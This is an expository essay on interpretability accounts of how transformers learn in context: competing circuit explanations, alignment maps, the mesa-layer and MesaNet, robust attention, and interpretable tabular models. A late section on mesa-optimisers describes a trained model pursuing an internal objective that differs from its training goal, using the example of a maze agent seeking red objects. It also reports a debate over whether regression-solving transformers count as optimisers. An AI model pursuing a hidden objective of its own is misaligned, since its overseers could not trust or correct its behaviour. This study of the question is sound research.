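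*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), by Kantamneni and Tegmark, proposes instead that the models represent numbers on a helix and add them with a version of the Clock. Some coordinates of the helix repeat with periods such as 10, while another increases steadily with the number.

Both accounts could be right about the same neuron. Suppose a neuron computes cos(2π(s − 5)/10) − 0.9, where s is the sum, and outputs zero if the result is negative. It is active only when s ends in 5, because the cosine is only 0.81 for sums ending in 4 or 6. Researchers could call it either a wave with a period of 10 or a heuristic for answers ending in 5. For 38 + 27, this neuron supports every answer ending in 5. If another neuron supports answers from 60 to 69, the two together favour 65.

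The accounts conflict over whether a single procedure covers all pairs of numbers. If the Clock account is complete, replacing the period-10 part of 38 with that of 34 should lower the last digit of the sum by 4 (wrapping around at 10), whatever the second number is. For 38 + 27, the last digit should change from 5 to 1. If the model uses a collection of separate heuristics instead, the replacement might have this effect for some second numbers but not others. Making such replacements across many pairs would show how much of a model's addition the Clock explains. The Clock could easily explain only part of it, because a model can combine a general method with special cases.

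### Counting the explanations of a small network

In these examples, researchers compared two or three accounts. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks so small that they could list the possible explanations. One network was an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

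The group first looked for circuits that compute XOR correctly with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates and found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two of 56 algorithms for XOR and looking for them in the network. Both passed every interchange intervention, and the group found 159 mappings between the two algorithms and the network's neurons.

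As the width of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of readings, but only up to four gates.

These counts probably overstate the problem for the regression models. Apart from a little added noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong account has few chances to fail. Many of the circuits may also differ by only a connection or two, and a circuit that works alone may not be the one that produces the answer in the full network. Still, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

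Studies of language models disagree about how much this matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different but functionally interchangeable circuits in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. If that is generally true, different circuits may be versions of a single explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and got circuits that are not interchangeable, in which case the explanation depends partly on the researcher's choices.

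### When the map does the computing

Testing a step match requires an alignment map, which translates a network's activations into the algorithm's variables and back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, one can match essentially any algorithm to any network that solves the same task. The proof assumes that different inputs give different activations in every layer, that each layer has activations leading to every possible output, and that the network has enough neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

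The earlier example of a model that estimates a slope shows why. The swap there should combine a slope of 5 from one context with a query of 3 from another, giving an output of 15. Since every input has its own activations, an unrestricted map can act as a table that pairs each activation with its slope and query. For the swapped combination, the table can list any activation that makes the later layers output 15. The intervention then succeeds even if the network never computes a slope.

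Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can also be learned in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one intermediate variable, the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the task. In a simpler task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, a non-linear map scored over 80% on an untrained network, where guessing would give about 50%.

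Flexible maps did not always succeed. For one equality-task algorithm, which starts by copying the first vector, no map scored much above 50%. Sutter's group thinks the maps were still too small. A perfect map can therefore exist and still be hard to find, but a high score from a flexible map is weak evidence that the network runs the algorithm.

### Ways to narrow the choice

One reply is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate activations but can't act as lookup tables. In the experiment with names, linear maps scored close to 100% only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's during training. Sutter's group found this suggestive but could not turn it into an argument for linearity, partly because linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet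 found a non-linear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained language model, although small recurrent networks do have non-linear representations.

Banning non-linear maps could also rule out correct explanations. In von Oswald's construction, the query's label slot holds −w·x_q. With one-dimensional inputs, recovering w means dividing by x_q, which no linear map can do. A search for w using linear maps would fail even though the network runs gradient descent exactly, while a search for the predictions or residuals would succeed. So anyone who restricts the maps also has to choose carefully which intermediate quantities to search for.

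Another reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Some such preference is necessary because every circuit is a faithful but not very useful interpretation of itself, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out. But simplicity can mean several things, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of minimal circuit. In the experiments by Méloux's group, neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation.

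Choosing the simplest circuit can even lead to the wrong explanation. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), two components A and B each copy the input, and the output is "A or B". Either component alone reproduces the output, so there are two smallest circuits, and each leaves out half of the mechanism. We can tell the circuits apart by intervening on single components. If the input is 1 and we set A to 0, the full network still outputs 1 because of B, but a circuit containing only A outputs 0. Only the circuit with both components predicts the result of every such intervention.

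Testing on new inputs is probably the most useful reply, because a lookup table has no entries for them. A map that captures how a network represents the order of names should work for any names the network can handle, but when Sutter's group trained an alignment map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. Two procedures that compute the same function still agree on all new inputs, and only interventions can tell them apart. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that even agreement under interventions may leave open where in the network each variable is. Fitting the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network, and testing both maps on the same unseen inputs, would show how much of the match comes from the map.

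## What an algorithmic account adds to understanding a model

An algorithmic account of a model can be useful even if another account fits the model equally well. Researchers have used such accounts to predict failures, design new layers, and judge whether a trained network contains its own optimiser.

### Predicting failures

Yan's group could predict how their model would fail at new noise levels because they had explained it as a ridge solver with a fixed penalty. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) similarly uses the known errors of two algorithms to study sequence models. In the paper's simplest task, each observation is the previous one multiplied by a matrix, plus noise. Every sequence has a new random matrix, which the model has to estimate as it reads.

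Least squares fits one matrix to all the consecutive pairs so far, while kernel regression, in the form of a softened induction head, averages what followed similar observations. Kernel regression therefore relies on close earlier observations, which are harder to find in high dimensions. Halving the distance to the nearest one takes about 4 times as many observations in two dimensions, but about a million times as many in 20. The error of well-regularised least squares depends mainly on the number of observations per dimension. In simulations that kept this ratio fixed, kernel regression got worse as the dimension grew, even with its bandwidth tuned each time, while least squares hardly changed.

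The two methods also differ in the attention they use: lookup needs a sharp softmax, whereas the group's least-squares constructions use linear attention. The researchers therefore replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to copy its outputs. When the dimension was high enough, replacing any layer after the first made little difference, which is good evidence against lookup in those layers. The first layer did need its softmax, apparently to copy each observation to the next position.

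That copying step explains a failure on a different task. The trained models received regression examples in the order x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2. A model that pairs every token with the next one learns from x_1 → y_1 and x_2 → y_2, but also from y_1 → x_2, which is meaningless. In a long context, half the pairs follow the true rule and half have unrelated targets. Because the inputs and labels had the same average size in these tests, least squares gives half the true weights, and its squared error stays at a quarter of the error from always predicting zero.

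In short contexts, the models' error rose briefly before it fell, and so did the error of least squares on the same pairs. Language models can show a similar early rise. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that the false pairs are one cause, although their evidence comes from small models. Fine-tuning a separator token placed after each label reduced the error considerably.

Error theory predicts only the failures the algorithm itself would have. It could not have predicted that Liu's transformer would fail on larger labels, because least squares does not fail on them.

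### A layer that solves least squares

If trained transformers spend several layers approximating a least-squares solution, a single layer that computes it directly should be able to replace them. Von Oswald and colleagues built such a layer, called the mesa-layer. Its output for a query q is

(Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ)(Σ_i k_i k_iᵀ + ρI)⁻¹ q,

where ρ is a penalty that each head learns. This is ridge regression from keys to values. With keys 1 and 2, values 2 and 4, a query of 3 and ρ = 1, it returns 5, the ridge prediction from the first section. Linear attention, which lacks the inverse, returns 30.

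A network with one softmax layer followed by one mesa-layer did better than a seven-layer softmax transformer on all three of the group's families of synthetic tasks. The researchers had suggested beforehand that such a gain would help verify their account. But least squares is an excellent method for these tasks, so a layer with least squares built in should do well regardless of how ordinary transformers solve them.

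The original layer processed tokens one at a time, which made training slow. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) replaced the layer's update with a conjugate gradient solver that can handle many positions in parallel, and let the layer gradually forget old tokens. The layer stores only the two sums in the formula, so its memory does not grow with the length of the text.

Several other recurrent layers also fit a regression in the context, but less thoroughly. DeltaNet takes one gradient step on the latest key-value pair. After a single pair with key 1 and value 2, DeltaNet with a step size of 0.2 predicts 0.4 for that key, while the mesa-layer with ρ = 0.01 predicts 1.98. Longhorn minimises a loss on the latest pair only, Titans adds momentum to its gradient steps, and Atlas fits a sliding window of recent tokens.

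The MesaNet researchers trained language models of up to 1 billion parameters, changing only the layer that combines information across positions and tuning the learning rate separately for each model. On average, MesaNet predicted text better than the other purely recurrent models and about as well as the transformer, though it did better than the transformer early in a text and worse later. On tests of recalling facts from the context, the transformer scored 52.3%, MesaNet 41.8% and DeltaNet 40.5%.

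The gap in recall may come from a limit on what a linear map can store. With keys of 128 coordinates, the size used here, a linear map can reproduce arbitrary values for at most 128 keys, which must be linearly independent. A text of 2,048 tokens can easily contain more associations than that. Softmax attention doesn't have this limit because it keeps every key and value.

Solver theory also helps explain what happens when the layer gets less computing time. Conjugate gradient generally needs more steps when the condition number is high. In most layers, one or two heads had condition numbers that grew as the text went on, and cutting the number of steps for all heads hurt predictions mainly at later tokens. Letting each head stop once its error was small enough worked about as well as running 30 fixed steps, and took about 9 steps on average. Such predictions are much safer here than in an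 ordinary transformer because the researchers built the solver into the layer.

### Robust attention and the PCA account

The kernel PCA account also led to a new layer, although the account failed when Sarıtaş and Yıldız checked it against trained weights. A few badly corrupted data points can easily distort the results of PCA. Teo and Nguyen reasoned that attention would have the same weakness and borrowed a remedy called principal component pursuit. It splits the matrix of keys into L + S, where L is low-rank, meaning its rows combine a few shared patterns, and S contains a small number of possibly very large corruptions.

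The algorithm alternates between two updates. It updates S by taking the part of the keys that L doesn't explain and shrinking each entry towards zero. With a threshold of 1, entries of 0.3, −0.5 and 6 become 0, 0 and 5, so only the large one counts as corruption. The standard method updates L by computing a low-rank approximation of the keys minus S. Teo and Nguyen use a softmax attention step instead, because attention outputs tend to be low-rank. After a few rounds, L becomes the layer's output.

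The table compares this layer with attention that uses the same vectors as queries and keys. The image model runs six rounds in its first layer, and the language model runs four rounds in each of its first four layers.

| Test | Baseline | Robust attention |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 70.4% | 71.5% |
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 41.5% | 42.8% |
| Accuracy under one adversarial attack (FGSM) | 23.4% | 27.2% |
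| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 36.4 | 35.3 |
| Perplexity after a word-swap attack | 44.3 | 43.2 |

There is no reason to doubt these gains, which are averages over five runs, but they don't support the claim that ordinary attention performs kernel PCA. The robust layer splits the keys, not their images in the kernel's feature space. It outputs a cleaned-up matrix instead of coordinates along principal components, and its design doesn't require the values to contain eigenvectors. Sarıtaş and Yıldız attribute the improvement to attention's role as a low-rank approximation inside the pursuit algorithm, an explanation that they didn't test but that doesn't depend on kernel PCA.

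A gain supports an account only if it would have been less likely had the account been false. Suppose the robust layer had an 80% chance of helping if attention does kernel PCA and a 70% chance if it doesn't. If the account started at even odds, the gain would raise its probability only to 53%. The extra rounds of computation could also help by themselves. Repeating attention the same number of times without the shrinking step would measure that effect, but even a gain due entirely to the shrinking would be weak evidence about how standard attention chooses its values.

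### Predictions that people can trace to examples

Designers can also build an algorithm into a model because they want its properties, without claiming that ordinary models use it. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin started from TabICL, a transformer that reads a table of labelled rows and predicts the labels of new ones. They replaced the MLP that produces its final answer with kernel regression on the model's embeddings, then fine-tuned the modified model. Each of its predictions is a weighted average of the training labels, so a doctor could look up which past patients received the most weight.

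The version with a Gaussian kernel averaged 82.9% accuracy over 55 datasets, the same as a version with an MLP and the same fine-tuning. But the kernel's weights on the training rows were too spread out to inspect by hand, about as diffuse as equal weights on 29% of the rows, or 2,900 rows in a table of 10,000. Using only the five nearest rows made the predictions easy to inspect, but accuracy dropped to 81.3%.

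Even with five rows, the weights give only part of the explanation. The transformer's embeddings depend on all the training labels, so changing one label can change every weight, unlike in ordinary Nadaraya-Watson regression. A row with almost no weight could still affect the prediction by helping to determine which other rows count as similar.

### Does the model contain an optimiser?

The mesa-layer is named after the mesa-optimiser, a concept in AI safety. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. If training produces a model that is itself an optimiser, the model is a mesa-optimiser and its internal objective is the mesa-objective.

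One concern is that the mesa-objective may differ from the training objective. For example, an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red might learn to seek red things. In a maze with blue doors, it would skilfully find its way to red objects instead of the doors.

Showing that a transformer is a mesa-optimiser requires evidence about its internal steps, because behaviour alone can't establish that a system is an optimiser under this definition. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so; its designer did the searching.

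Von Oswald and colleagues claimed to have found mesa-optimisers in their sequence models. As in the group's earlier regression experiments, a single trained layer of linear attention matched one gradient step almost exactly. With more layers, repeating the step becomes awkward, because each position sees only earlier tokens and so stores residuals from weights fitted to less data. The group's construction for deeper models instead uses its layers to approximate

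(SSᵀ + ρI)⁻¹ s,

where s is the current observation and the columns of S are the earlier ones. One gradient step then gives the ridge prediction.

In trained softmax transformers, linear probes read this quantity more accurately in deeper layers and longer contexts. Models with three and seven layers also had nearly the same errors as three and seven steps of the construction, respectively. This match is more convincing because the researchers had tuned the construction for accuracy, not to imitate the models. Still, it is a match in outputs, and the probes alone don't establish that the models carry out the same steps. In a FAR.AI talk, *Mechanistic Interpretability of In-Context Learning*, von Oswald presented a much broader hypothesis, that next-token prediction in transformers is a gradient-based mesa-optimiser, which the results from small models don't establish for language.

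People also disagree about whether a confirmed case would matter. Commenters debated the earlier gradient-descent construction under the Alignment Forum post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*. One side argued that such a transformer fits the 2019 definition because it uses gradient descent to reduce a squared error. They said it would be too strict to require an optimiser to seek power or plan for real-world consequences, since the gradient descent that trains neural networks does neither.

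A commenter on the other side replied that the worrying arguments about optimisers depend on what they optimise. If an objective doesn't assess real-world consequences, there is little reason to expect the system to seek resources or resist interference. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, argued that the weights don't explicitly represent the objective. They contain the gradient step for squared error, but no separate loss that someone could replace. With absolute error, the first step on labels 2 and 4 would use only their signs, 1 and 1, and linear attention can't convert labels to signs. If a fixed procedure like this counts as an optimiser, so does any program, because some function is always highest when the program does what it does.

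A participant who found this persuasive asked what would happen if a prompt or a single parameter could switch the circuit between three losses. There may be no clear point at which changing the objective becomes replacing the circuit. The mesa-layer is an intermediate case because its squared-error loss and solver are fixed, but training determines the keys and values, and therefore what the layer predicts and what it predicts from.

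The definition also makes the answer depend on details that seem to have little to do with danger. A network that approaches the least-squares solution by gradient steps arguably searches for it, while one that computes it by division, as in Hagiwara's construction, does not, even though both could give the same predictions on every input.

The false pairs in the regression test perhaps better illustrate the original worry. Fitting every pair of neighbouring tokens was the right internal objective for the training sequences, but the models apparently kept doing this on regression prompts and gave worse answers as a result. This small mismatch between objectives results only in bad predictions, and it doesn't suggest that the models want anything. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective, so finding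 a regression solver would not settle whether a model has goals of its own.

### How much of the model the account covers

Most of these accounts describe what attention does with a set of features but not where the features come from. When von Oswald's group made the sequences non-linear, least squares described the transformers' performance only if it was run on the true non-linear features instead of the raw observations. Early MLP layers had learned features from which a linear probe could recover the true ones, but the account doesn't explain how the MLPs compute these features.

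In the tabular model, the learned embeddings account for much of the accuracy. With a similar number of neighbours, nearest-neighbour prediction was about 5 percentage points more accurate using the embeddings than using the original columns. On a diabetes dataset, the embeddings placed patients close together if they had similar glucose levels and body mass index, both established risk factors. Kernel regression takes the embeddings as given, so Miftachov and colleagues found this pattern by examining the neighbours.

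MesaNet comes closest to a language model with a known algorithm in every attention layer. Its designers can write down the regression problem that each head solves and check how accurately the head solves it. But to explain why the model produced a particular word, they would still need to know what the keys and values represent and what the MLPs between the layers do with the solutions.
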